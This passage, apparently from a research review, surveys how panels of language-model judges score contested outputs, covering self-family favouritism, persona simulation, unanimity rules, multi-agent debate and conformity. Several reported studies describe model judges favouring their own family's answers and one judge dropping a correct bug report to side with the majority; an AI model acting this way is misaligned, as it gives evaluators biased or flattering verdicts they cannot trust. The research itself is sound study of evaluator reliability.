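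For factual questions, the evaluator can buy some labels. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 labelled items, but determining which of two similarly accurate judges is better would take many more.

Researchers can't use labels to find a single best judge of contested outputs, because the result can depend on who does the labelling. If supporters of assisted dying labelled 300 replies as fair or unfair, the "best" model would be the one that agreed with them most often. If opponents labelled the same replies, a different model might score highest. Keeping several models on the panel avoids having to choose one of them, but it doesn't make the panel neutral, because all the models may lean the same way.

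### Choosing judges for each output

Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel on MNLI only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. But each judge's weight was the same for every item, even though a judge may be reliable on short answers and poor on long ones.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks a new jury of models for each output. For each of ten models, they trained a predictor to estimate whether that model's score would be close to a human expert's, based on features of the text such as its length, complexity and topic. The system picks the models with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the models with higher predictions.

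The researchers' system worked better on average than every fixed panel and every single judge in all six combinations of task and criterion. One task was to score whether an answer was grounded in the retrieved documents. On a scale of agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship, the system scored 0.68, the best single judge 0.63 and a plain average of all ten judges 0.58.

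Accuracy improved as juries grew to between five and eight members, then declined slightly. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that judges beyond the fifth add little, because here the system adds judges it predicts will do well on that particular text. Accuracy starts to decline when the system has to add judges predicted to be less reliable.

The system needs human scores to learn from, and what it learned transferred only partly to new subjects. It also learns to reproduce the judgments of whoever gave the scores, so a version trained on one expert's opinions about assisted dying would choose the models most likely to agree with that expert. An evaluator could train separate versions on supporters' and opponents' scores, much as jury learning predicts different people's ratings, but the researchers did not test this.

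A fixed panel can also become more accurate when weaker judges replace some of the strongest. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with the most accurate five or seven of 32 models and swapped at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The strong models had been duplicating one another's errors, so the swaps made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

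### When a judge and a candidate share a family

A judge from the same family as the chatbot under test may favour it. In Verga and colleagues' study, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while people ranked it fourth. This one case can't show whether GPT-4 favoured its own family or differed from people for other reasons.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, designed a more careful test with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own text.

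To test whether judges favour their own model family, the researchers compared different judges on the same answers. Checking whether each judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families would mix favouritism with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge not at all.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge in the same family | Average support from the other three judges |
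|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family got more support from its own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. This advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length, style and human opinions of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it. Judges assigned each word-piece in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the measured advantage by 61 per cent.

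The researchers then compared the panels' verdicts with those of a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, the panel reached a different verdict from the balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because any change of membership alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of its verdicts.

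Swapping the order of the two answers also changed these judges' choice of winner in 55.4 per cent of cases, more often than a coin toss would. Newer judges may be more consistent, and the study covered general answer quality, not political balance. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary when a company's own model grades its chatbot for even-handedness. A panel comparing two companies' chatbots should include a judge from each company or from neither, and it should see every pair of answers in both orders.

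### Models prompted to answer as members of a group

An evaluator who wants a mixed panel might tell one model to answer as a 70-year-old woman, a young conservative or a disabled man. This is far cheaper than recruiting such people. To test whether this works, a researcher needs ratings of the same texts from real members of each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) assembles such ratings of offensiveness and politeness.

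The evidence so far is discouraging. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive people in three age groups would find texts. The model's estimates were off by more than 19 percentage points on average, with or without an assigned persona. With a persona, its estimates were worst for people aged 50 and over, off by 28 points.

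The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. The persona version's margins contained the true figure only 13 per cent of the time, barely more than the 12 per cent without a persona. Two methods that used human ratings to correct the model's predictions had margins that contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time, and average errors of about 4 and 6 points. An evaluator can therefore use a model to get more out of a sample of human ratings, but should not replace the sample with personas.

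*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding attributes to a persona prompt can reduce the model's agreement with people. Models also simulate some groups worse than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five models to describe themselves in various roles and found much less variety among non-binary personas than among male ones. The moderators who designed juries for Gordon and colleagues gave non-binary people a far larger share of seats than they had in the data. If personas filled those seats, several jurors could reflect the same stereotype.

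Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Beyond a Single Judge*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 7,000 screenshots of computer interfaces and compared each score with the average of five human ratings of the same screenshot.

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| One rating | 0.716 |
| Average over five differently worded prompts | 0.789 |
| Average over five personas, with labels only | 0.811 |
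| The same, with each persona's recorded answers to questions about its preferences | 0.891 |
| The same, with discussion and weighted scores | 0.922 |

Persona labels worked barely better than rewording the prompt. Most of the later improvement came from the recorded answers, which gave each persona a more detailed character to stay consistent with. But those answers came from the simulated personas rather than real users.

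Wu and colleagues also found that personas with different levels of technical skill ranked the interfaces differently, especially on how much control they gave the user. They did not check whether real users with different skill levels disagree in the same way. A panel could predict the average person's score well and still be wrong about how two groups differ.

Even an accurate demographic persona would miss most of the differences between raters. In Gordon and colleagues' data, knowing people's groups gave less than a third of the improvement gained from knowing the individuals. A model told to judge the reply on assisted dying as a disabled person can only draw on what its training text associates with disability. It may well flag the sentence that presents disability as an understandable reason for wanting to die. That would give the evaluator a useful warning to check with disabled raters,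 but no evidence of how many of them object.

### Requiring every model to agree

Unanimity is easiest to study when a question has a right answer. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open-weight models write database queries for 82 requests about a shop, such as finding which products sell above average. This produced 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human expert's query on ten test databases.

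The same six models then served as judges. The researchers tried every possible jury of one to six members and accepted a query only if the whole jury approved it. They describe the results approximately:

| Jury size | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all by the most lenient judges, far fewer by strict ones | More than 60% by some lenient judges |
| 2 or 3 | Nearly all by the best juries | Somewhat under 60% by the best juries |
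| 4 or 5 | Fewer | Few, with little difference between juries |
| 6 | Fewer still | Fewer still |

Each added judge can veto a query, so larger juries accept fewer queries, both correct and wrong. For the best single judges, the gap between the two acceptance rates was just under 40 percentage points. The best pairs and trios did only slightly better, evidently because the judges' mistakes overlapped a great deal. If three judges each accepted 60 per cent of wrong queries and erred independently, all three would accept the same wrong query only 22 per cent of the time.

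Five of the six models handled almost every request, so most of the 492 queries were probably correct, and the rates for wrong queries are based on far fewer cases. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so we can't tell from their results whether unanimity was the better rule. Unanimity does suit their purpose, because a person can review a rejected query, while an accepted error may go unnoticed.

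When a contested output must pass every judge, whichever judge is strictest decides the result. If one model on a panel of six treats palliative care as essential to a fair account of assisted dying, every reply that omits it fails. The evaluator may want that standard, but should choose it rather than get it by accident from the mix of models.

Averaging scores gives no judge a veto, but a faulty judge, such as one that refuses to answer sensitive questions or gives everything the same score, can still distort the result. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study backed by experiments with 13 judges, shows that one corrupted judge can bias an ordinary average without limit, and proposes a more robust way to average. A bounded scale limits this bias. If four judges give a reply 5 out of 6 and a faulty one gives it 0, the mean falls to 4 while the median stays at 5.

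Robust methods such as the median have a drawback when people disagree about values, because they treat an unusual score as a probable fault. If only one model objected to a sentence about disability, its score would have no more influence on the median than a broken model's. Someone should read the outlying judge's reasons before discarding its score.

### Comparing a panel with the spread of human opinion

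Nearly all the accuracy figures so far depend on a single reference label for each item, which ignores everyone who chose another answer. On contested outputs, a high error correlation might just mean that the judges share values that the labelers don't hold. That would still matter to an evaluator who wants a representative panel, but better reasoning by the judges wouldn't fix it.

An evaluator can measure whether judges favor answers from their own model family by comparing how different judges vote on the same answers, and can test for order effects by swapping the order of the answers. Neither check needs a reference label, so both work as well on replies about assisted dying as on arithmetic.

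Li, Yu and Li compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human answers instead of a single label. For each item, they summed the squared differences between the panel's share of votes and the human share for each answer. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would, on average, come as close to the human shares as the panel did.

Suppose 60 per cent of a population finds the reply on assisted dying fair and 40 per cent doesn't. One random person's vote has an expected squared distance of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.48, from the population's opinion. For the average vote of m random people, it is 0.48/m. If all 32 models on a panel call the reply fair, the panel's squared distance is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32, so on this reply the panel is as accurate as 0.48/0.32, or 1.5, random people. If 24 models call it fair and 8 don't, the panel is as accurate as about eleven.

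On the three sentence tests that Kohli used, panels of 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people, so an evaluator could do about as well by asking four people. The researchers estimate that adding more models with the same pattern of errors would never raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

These tests concern the meaning of sentences, so people disagree about language more than about values. The researchers also tested a different panel on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, which is closer to a contested output. For that panel, they report how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, which doesn't measure how close the panel came to human opinion. The judges were as varied as 2.84 people, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 for the panels in the sentence tests.

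Panels may be least representative where opinion is most divided. To match the human split, about 19 per cent of the votes on Kohli's panel would have had to change on the third of the MNLI pairs where people agreed most, and 35 per cent on the third where they disagreed most. This increase is partly because the panel has only nine votes. Even if nine people were drawn at random from a population split 40, 35 and 25 per cent between three answers, about 19 per cent of their votes, on average, would have to change to match the population's split.

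In Kohli's data, disagreement among the models had a correlation of just 0.30 with disagreement among people. An evaluator who sent human raters only the replies on which the models disagreed would therefore miss many that divide people, so the human raters should also get a random sample of the replies on which every model agreed.

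## Experiments with model judges that discuss before voting

Model judges that vote separately can't correct one another. If one judge overlooks a sentence about safeguards in the reply on assisted dying, its mistaken vote stands, even if another judge has quoted that sentence in its reasons. Some evaluators therefore let the judges exchange views before voting, which researchers call multi-agent debate.

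The discussion usually begins with a blind vote, in which each model judges the output and gives its reasons without seeing anyone else's. Each model then reads the others' votes and reasons and votes again. After one or more rounds, the majority of the final votes decides. In some versions, the models continue until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tests agreement thresholds of more than half, more than 66 per cent and all of the agents, as well as ballots on which agents rank the answers or divide 25 points among them.

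As with jurors, the final vote count doesn't show whether a model judge was persuaded or just gave in, but experimenters can control exactly what each model sees.

### What one round of discussion does

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The reference labels came from running the code on a full set of tests. After a blind vote, each judge saw the other six judges' votes and up to 400 characters of each one's reasons, without names and in random order. The judges then voted again, and repeated this for three rounds.

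| | Blind vote | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of the disagreement disappeared in the first round, but the majority corrected only two verdicts. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was still wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them.

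Dissent of any kind had been a weak sign that the majority was wrong about this code. The judges split on about 60 per cent of it, and a divided majority was wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a unanimous one. A close vote was a much stronger sign of error. Among all 600 pieces of code, four-to-three majorities were wrong 35 per cent of the time and larger majorities 15 per cent. An evaluator could have sent the close votes to a person for checking, but none remained after two rounds of discussion.

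Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of the tests. In the votes taken before discussion, this corrected the verdict on two pieces of code and made no correct verdict wrong. After discussion it changed no verdicts, because one vote can only reverse a four-to-three majority and discussion had eliminated those close votes. Replacing one of the seven models with a human rater after the discussion would have had no effect either.

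The table covers only 291 of the 600 pieces of code, because Shu dropped any item on which a judge gave an unreadable answer. The judges had split four to three on 28.5 per cent of the dropped items but only 3.4 per cent of those kept, so the experiment provides the least evidence on the hardest cases. One judge gave most of the unreadable answers. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round, but this analysis covered only 298 items. The result was similar in a smaller test on mathematics problems, where unanimity rose from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

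### Why the judges converged

Shu then repeated the first round under three other conditions. The table gives the results for the 280 pieces of code with readable votes in every condition.

| What judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind vote, for comparison | 43% |
| Only a request to look carefully again | 84% |
| Random votes with stock reasons | 78% |
| The other judges' real votes, without reasons | 90% |
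| The other judges' real votes and reasons | 94% |

Asking the judges to look again, without any contact between them, produced about 80 per cent of the full rise in agreement. Showing them the real votes without reasons, which isolates the effect of knowing the count, added about 6 points. Showing the reasons as well added another 4. This division is rough because the judges saw short extracts that may have cut off the best arguments.

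Random votes contain no information about the code, so they should show whether judges simply follow a majority. Of the judges that changed their votes in this condition, 89.5 per cent moved towards the random majority. But Shu had set the random votes to "correct" 82 per cent of the time, so about 99 per cent of the random majorities were for "correct". Most of the code was correct, so judges might have moved in that direction without seeing any votes. In a fairer test, half the random majorities would be for "incorrect".

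Some judges clearly deferred to the majority. One had found a real bug but withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers considered the code correct. Models changed their votes at very different rates, from 0.7 per cent of the time for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.6.

Even an evaluator who never lets judges communicate can therefore lose their disagreement by asking them to check their work.

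### Discussion compared with solitary reflection

Discussion gives models more time to work on a question, which could improve their answers even if they learned nothing from each other. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) controlled for this by having the models in some groups discuss and those in other groups reflect alone for the same number of rounds. Each group consisted of three copies of one small open-weight model: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, safety and values.

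For Qwen and Gemma, the majority was 1.2 percentage points more accurate after three rounds of discussion than in the first vote. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance. In all three models, unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after reflection.

The agents also became less independent. Batra and colleagues took questions on which the three agents initially disagreed and followed their answers over twelve rounds. By the end, three agents that discussed were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three that reflected alone. Kohli had found that nine separate judges were worth about two independent votes, so discussion further reduces the independence of panels that already have little.

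The two studies' results differed when judges reconsidered alone. In Shu's experiment, reconsidering without discussion removed roughly 70 per cent of the splits. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, only about 36 per cent of the groups that had disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, compared with 94 to 99 per cent after discussion. This may be because Shu's judges always chose the most probable next word, while Batra and colleagues' agents picked words partly at random, which keeps producing varied answers. The judges' instructions also differed between the two experiments.

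### What happened on value questions

Some of the value questions had reference labels, such as whether a student should hand in a classmate's essay if nobody would find out. Batra and colleagues report separate results on these for two models:

| Labelled value questions | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Majority correct, first vote | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| Majority correct, after discussion | 89.6% | 86.0% |
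| Unanimous errors, after reflection | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Unanimous errors, after discussion | 9.7% | 12.8% |

A model wrote some of these questions along with their labels, and the researchers document no independent check by people.

Other questions had no label. One asked whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom. On moral trade-offs like this one, Qwen groups were unanimous 37 percentage points more often after discussion than after reflection. The difference was 34 points on public policy and close to zero on clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed. Discussion therefore added the most agreement on the questions that most resemble contested outputs.

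These agents were copies of one model, so their disagreements came from chance variation in its answers. If a model finds the reply on assisted dying fair 60 per cent of the time, three copies voting separately would all agree only 28 per cent of the time, and an evaluator who repeated the vote could see that the model is close to undecided. The evaluator can't see this if the copies nearly always agree after discussion.

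Batra and colleagues also made agents answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that changed their answers after reading their peers, 65 per cent already gave the new answer before reasoning, compared with 22 per cent of those that changed while reflecting alone. On moral trade-offs and questions about ethical frameworks, the figure after discussion was 75 to 78 per cent. A judge that changes its vote may therefore have made that choice before writing its reasons.

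When the researchers showed agents only their peers' answers or only their peers' reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the combined effect on value questions. This does not necessarily contradict Shu's finding that votes without reasons produced nearly as much unanimity as full discussion, because the studies measure different things. An argument can shift a model's preference without changing its vote. A peer's reasoning also usually reveals which answer the peer favours.

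### Which judge gives way on a moral question

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied disagreement between different models. They chose the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs of models had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their votes just to reach consensus.

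When both models voted at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude changed its verdict in 28 per cent of its debates with GPT-4.1, and Gemini in 41 per cent. As a result, when GPT-4.1 and Claude first disagreed and later reached consensus, they settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict at least 87 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the figure was at least 98 per cent.

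GPT-4.1 found the person asking blameless in 79 to 85 per cent of the dilemmas, Claude in about 55 per cent and Gemini in about 51 per cent. Discussion thus moved the panel towards the values of the model least likely to change its verdict. Averaging the first votes would have given each model equal weight.

Having the models vote in turn changed which one deferred to the other. When Claude voted first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round. When GPT-4.1 voted first, only 40 per cent did, whereas the two agreed in 66 per cent of debates when neither saw the other's vote. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each vote already cast for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by about nine and Gemini's by five, but had no effect on Claude's. Evenly split mock juries were also more likely to reach the verdict favoured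 by the side that voted first.

Discussion can also shift the values a panel expresses. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas to consider alone, in pairs or in threes. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, every model judged the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, though apparently by a different mechanism. A panel of models that discussed the reply on assisted dying might likewise reach a verdict that none of its members would have reached alone.

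### People and models judging the same arguments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model panels on one task. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, about a little-known technology. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and some panels then discussed it among themselves.

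Human panels did best when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The accuracy of these panels rose from 45.8 per cent before reading the AI debate to 65.3 per cent after it, while the accuracy of simple-majority panels rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. These gains came mostly from reading the debate. Individual judges from the same pool were right 61.3 per cent of the time afterwards, so combining their votes added only 1 to 4 points. The researchers calculated both panel results from existing answers rather than running separate voting panels.

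Half of the model judges were first instructed to hold a false belief about the technology, and the other half a true one. Neither simple nor weighted voting significantly improved the accuracy of these panels, and increasing their size from three judges to seven did not help. The next table isolates the effect of discussion among the judges after they had read the debate.

| Panel | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
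|---|---|---|
| People only | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People in a group with two models | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The only statistically significant changes were the fall among judges required to agree and the rise in mixed panels. People gained from hearing the AI debaters but not from talking to each other, so the title's contrast between humans and models does not apply to discussion within a panel.

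The mixed panels are an exception to Carro and colleagues' conclusion that no multi-judge method significantly helped models. Part of their 6-point gain may be a recovery, since their accuracy before they read the debate had been 61.3 per cent. But the way their minorities behaved also suggests that discussion worked better for them:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who were corrected |
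|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, a minority judge was more likely to give up a correct answer after discussion than a wrong one. The opposite was true in mixed panels, although with three judges the difference between uniform and mixed panels could be due to chance. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the difference.

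Minority judges were much more likely to change their answers when the panel had to agree. In three-judge uniform panels, 54 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent when the panel could end divided. Accuracy fell most in panels where most judges started with the true belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

All these statements were either true or false. On a contested output, a mixed panel might still give minority views a better hearing, but the evaluator couldn't count how many of those views were right.

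### Why the *12 Angry Men* panels hung

In the film *12 Angry Men*, one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) re-enacted the film with twelve agents that spoke in turn and voted after every twelve turns. All twelve used either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout. The jury hung in 17 of the 18 runs and acquitted in the other. Real juries that start with at least ten votes on one side hang only about 3 per cent of the time.

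This looks like the opposite of Shu's result, but Shu's judges had no position to defend, while these agents' instructions gave them reasons not to change their votes. Each agent played a character from the film, with that character's biases, emotional triggers and main arguments. In two of the three conditions, the instructions also assigned a starting vote. An agent told to play an angry man who is sure of the defendant's guilt is following its instructions when it refuses to change its vote.

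The starting votes can't fully explain the hung juries, because when Ersoz removed them, all three GPT-4o juries and two of the three Llama juries still hung. The characters' biases remained and may have been enough to prevent agreement. Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to their judges, but instructed them to revise a belief if the debate gave strong reasons. In their three-judge uniform panels, a quarter of the minority judges changed their answers.

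The choice of model matters too. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict even without an assigned persona, as long as it voted at the same time as its opponent. Ersoz attributes the difference between GPT-4o and Llama to how heavily each company trained its model on human feedback, but the models differ in many other ways. Both models are now old, and Ersoz's experiment used one famous case with three runs per condition. Runs also ended after three polls without a change, so some juries stopped after only 36 turns.

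The re-enactment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary model judges would deadlock. It is more useful as a warning about personas. A panel of models told to play supporters and opponents of assisted dying could stay divided because of those instructions, so the evaluator should not treat that deadlock as a sign that the reply is unfair.

### When to overturn the majority

An evaluator might try to identify any cases where discussion leaves a correct judge outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions with known answers and then discuss them for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them (25.5 per cent).

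Always siding with the minority would correct 175 answers but make 511 correct ones wrong. The researchers instead trained a small statistical model, not a language model, to predict in which splits the minority was right. It used 22 features of each discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position or offered new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.

| Who decided whether to overturn the majority | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Change in overall accuracy |
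|---|---|---|---|
| The statistical model | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the whole discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |

GPT-4o identified more of the cases where the minority was correct, but it overturned far too many correct majorities. He and colleagues think it shared the blind spots of the models it was judging.

The statistical model's gain is small, and the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions to maximise it. With one cut-off for all six sets, the best gain was 1.1 points. The method worked best on arithmetic, where all 11 of its reversals were right. On common-sense questions, where more than one answer can be plausible, three of its reversals were right and two were wrong.

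The published totals also imply that unanimous answers were right about 74 per cent of the time, no more often than majority answers in split votes. An evaluator who reviewed only the split votes would miss most of the errors.

This method can't determine when to overturn a majority on a contested output, because it learns from cases in which someone knows the minority was right. An evaluator could still use similar signs to choose which dissents a person should read first. For example, a dissent deserves attention if the judge kept its view through two rounds and raised a point nobody answered, even if no label could prove the judge right.

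### How model conformity compares with human conformity

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted Asch's experiment for twelve open-weight models. Each model faced seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Some trials labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another group. The groups were humans and AIs, different model families, or arbitrary blue and green groups. The figures for humans below come from earlier experiments.

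| Who gave the wrong answer | People who went along | Models that went along |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Peers from the same group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Peers from another group | 8% | 7.6% |

Models conformed less than people on average, although the tasks were not all the same and one small Llama model conformed 41 per cent of the time. Group labels influenced models in the same direction as people, but less strongly. Hiding which company made each judge, as Shu did, is a simple precaution against this influence.

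An ally makes people much less likely to conform, but a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference to models. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. Other studies that Soffer and colleagues cite found that an ally reduced conformity on visual tasks but increased it on multiple-choice questions. So seating two dissenters together, which helps human jurors resist the majority, may do little for models.

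The first majority usually wins among both people and models. Batra and colleagues found that when a group of three began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. Kalven and Zeisel found that real juries did so about nine times in ten, though their figure covers all verdicts and much larger groups. Models settle faster than jurors, who often argue for hours. In Shu's experiment, 93 per cent of the rise in unanimity came in the first round.

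Some jurors vote with the majority but privately disagree, and a counterpart among models is harder to find. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for one in models' internal representations, using two-step questions. To name the capital of someone's home country, for instance, a model first has to work out the country. Agents that adopted a wrong majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact that led to the correct one. This does not show that they believed it. When a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong answer, the representation mostly disappeared, so its absence does not prove that a model's judgment has changed.

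Longer discussion brought out more considerations in Grim and colleagues' simulation, but it might not do so among models. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) traced important facts and minority concerns through discussions between models and found that some facts dropped out without any sign of the loss in the final consensus.

### Which jury remedies researchers have tried on models

Researchers have directly tested three remedies from jury research on models, each at least once: voting simultaneously, mixing the panel's membership, and letting a panel end in disagreement. They have also tried changing the judges' instructions.

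Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that discussion improved accuracy more when they told agents not to withhold dissent. When Ersoz told jurors to weigh all the evidence and not cling to their first instinct, Llama's average number of vote changes per run rose from two to six, while GPT-4o's stayed at one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to value consensus as much as correctness, which made them change their verdicts more often but agree no more often. An instruction that works on one model may fail on another, so an evaluator has to test it on the panel that will use it.

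Asking models to reason before they answer has mixed effects, because it may make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones. It halved conformity to a wrong majority in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. But Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped more with reasoning turned off, because agents that reasoned were less willing to reconsider a minority answer.

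The case for using other remedies with model judges still rests only on analogy with human juries. None of these experiments required the majority to answer each dissenter's objection before the result became final, gave a deadlocked case to a fresh panel, compared panels that voted early with panels that discussed the evidence first, or added a private ballot after the discussion. For a model, a private ballot could be a final prompt saying that the other judges will never see its answer. An evaluator could give half the panels this prompt and the other half an ordinary final vote, then check whether more dissenters keep their position when the vote is private.

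## Whether people accept a jury's decision as legitimate

Suppose a panel votes eight to four that the reply on assisted dying is fair. An opponent of legalisation who finds the reply one-sided has no answer key to check the verdict against, so she can only decide whether to accept it anyway. Her decision may depend on who sat on the panel and how they reached their verdict.

A panel has perceived legitimacy when people accept its right to decide. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether people ought to accept an authority. A company could raise perceived legitimacy without raising normative legitimacy, for example by advertising its judges' credentials while giving them a badly written question.

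Most of the evidence on this subject, including a survey by Pan and colleagues, concerns content moderation, in which a social media platform decides whether to remove or label people's posts. The survey measured perceived legitimacy with questions adapted from research on public support for high courts. Respondents said how far they agreed with five statements about a decision-maker: they were satisfied with how it handled the decision, it can be trusted, it can be fair and impartial, the platform should keep using it, and it should have the authority to decide.

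### What jurors think of their own juries

In 2020, Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed "digital juries", small groups of users who rule on disputed posts. Fan thought existing moderation did little to build public trust, according to Harvard MDE's *Doing social media justice*.

Fan and Zhang recruited 82 people, formed juries of six and compared three procedures. In the first, participants read the platform's decision and its reasons. In the second, blind voting, each juror separately scored a post's toxicity and recommended an action. In the third, deliberation, jurors talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting, and could change their votes afterwards.

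Participants rated the juries, which either deliberated or voted blind, above the platform's usual procedure for legitimacy, trust, fairness, equality and care, but not for effectiveness. 55 per cent of participants liked the usual procedure least of the three. Juries that deliberated scored higher for care than those that voted blind. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

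*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) repeated part of this study with a unanimity rule. Groups of two to five jurors with similar politics discussed political Reddit posts that the researchers had rated borderline. Both liberal and conservative jurors thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. Yet they removed only eight posts, while Reddit's moderators had removed 148 from the collections the researchers used.

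The default verdict may explain some of this leniency. The system scored unrated posts as harmless and took no action on them, so a jury could reach unanimity without rating a post. Eight of the 30 jurors who completed the final survey wanted clearer rules, eight felt short of time, and two mentioned social pressure to change their votes.

Jurors in both studies may have liked the process because they had a say in the result, but most people affected by an evaluator's verdict will only read about the panel.

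### Agreement with the outcome

Pan and colleagues surveyed 93 American Facebook users about moderation decisions they had played no part in. Each person saw four posts that had divided opinion in an earlier survey, along with a decision to remove each one or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users, but had chosen every outcome at random.

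The second column below shows how far each process scored above or below the average, on a scale that spans 20 points. The remaining columns show the share of participants who named each process when asked to compare all four.

| Process | Legitimacy compared with average | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 9% | 28% |
| Paid contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 35% | 9% |
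| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 34% | 51% |

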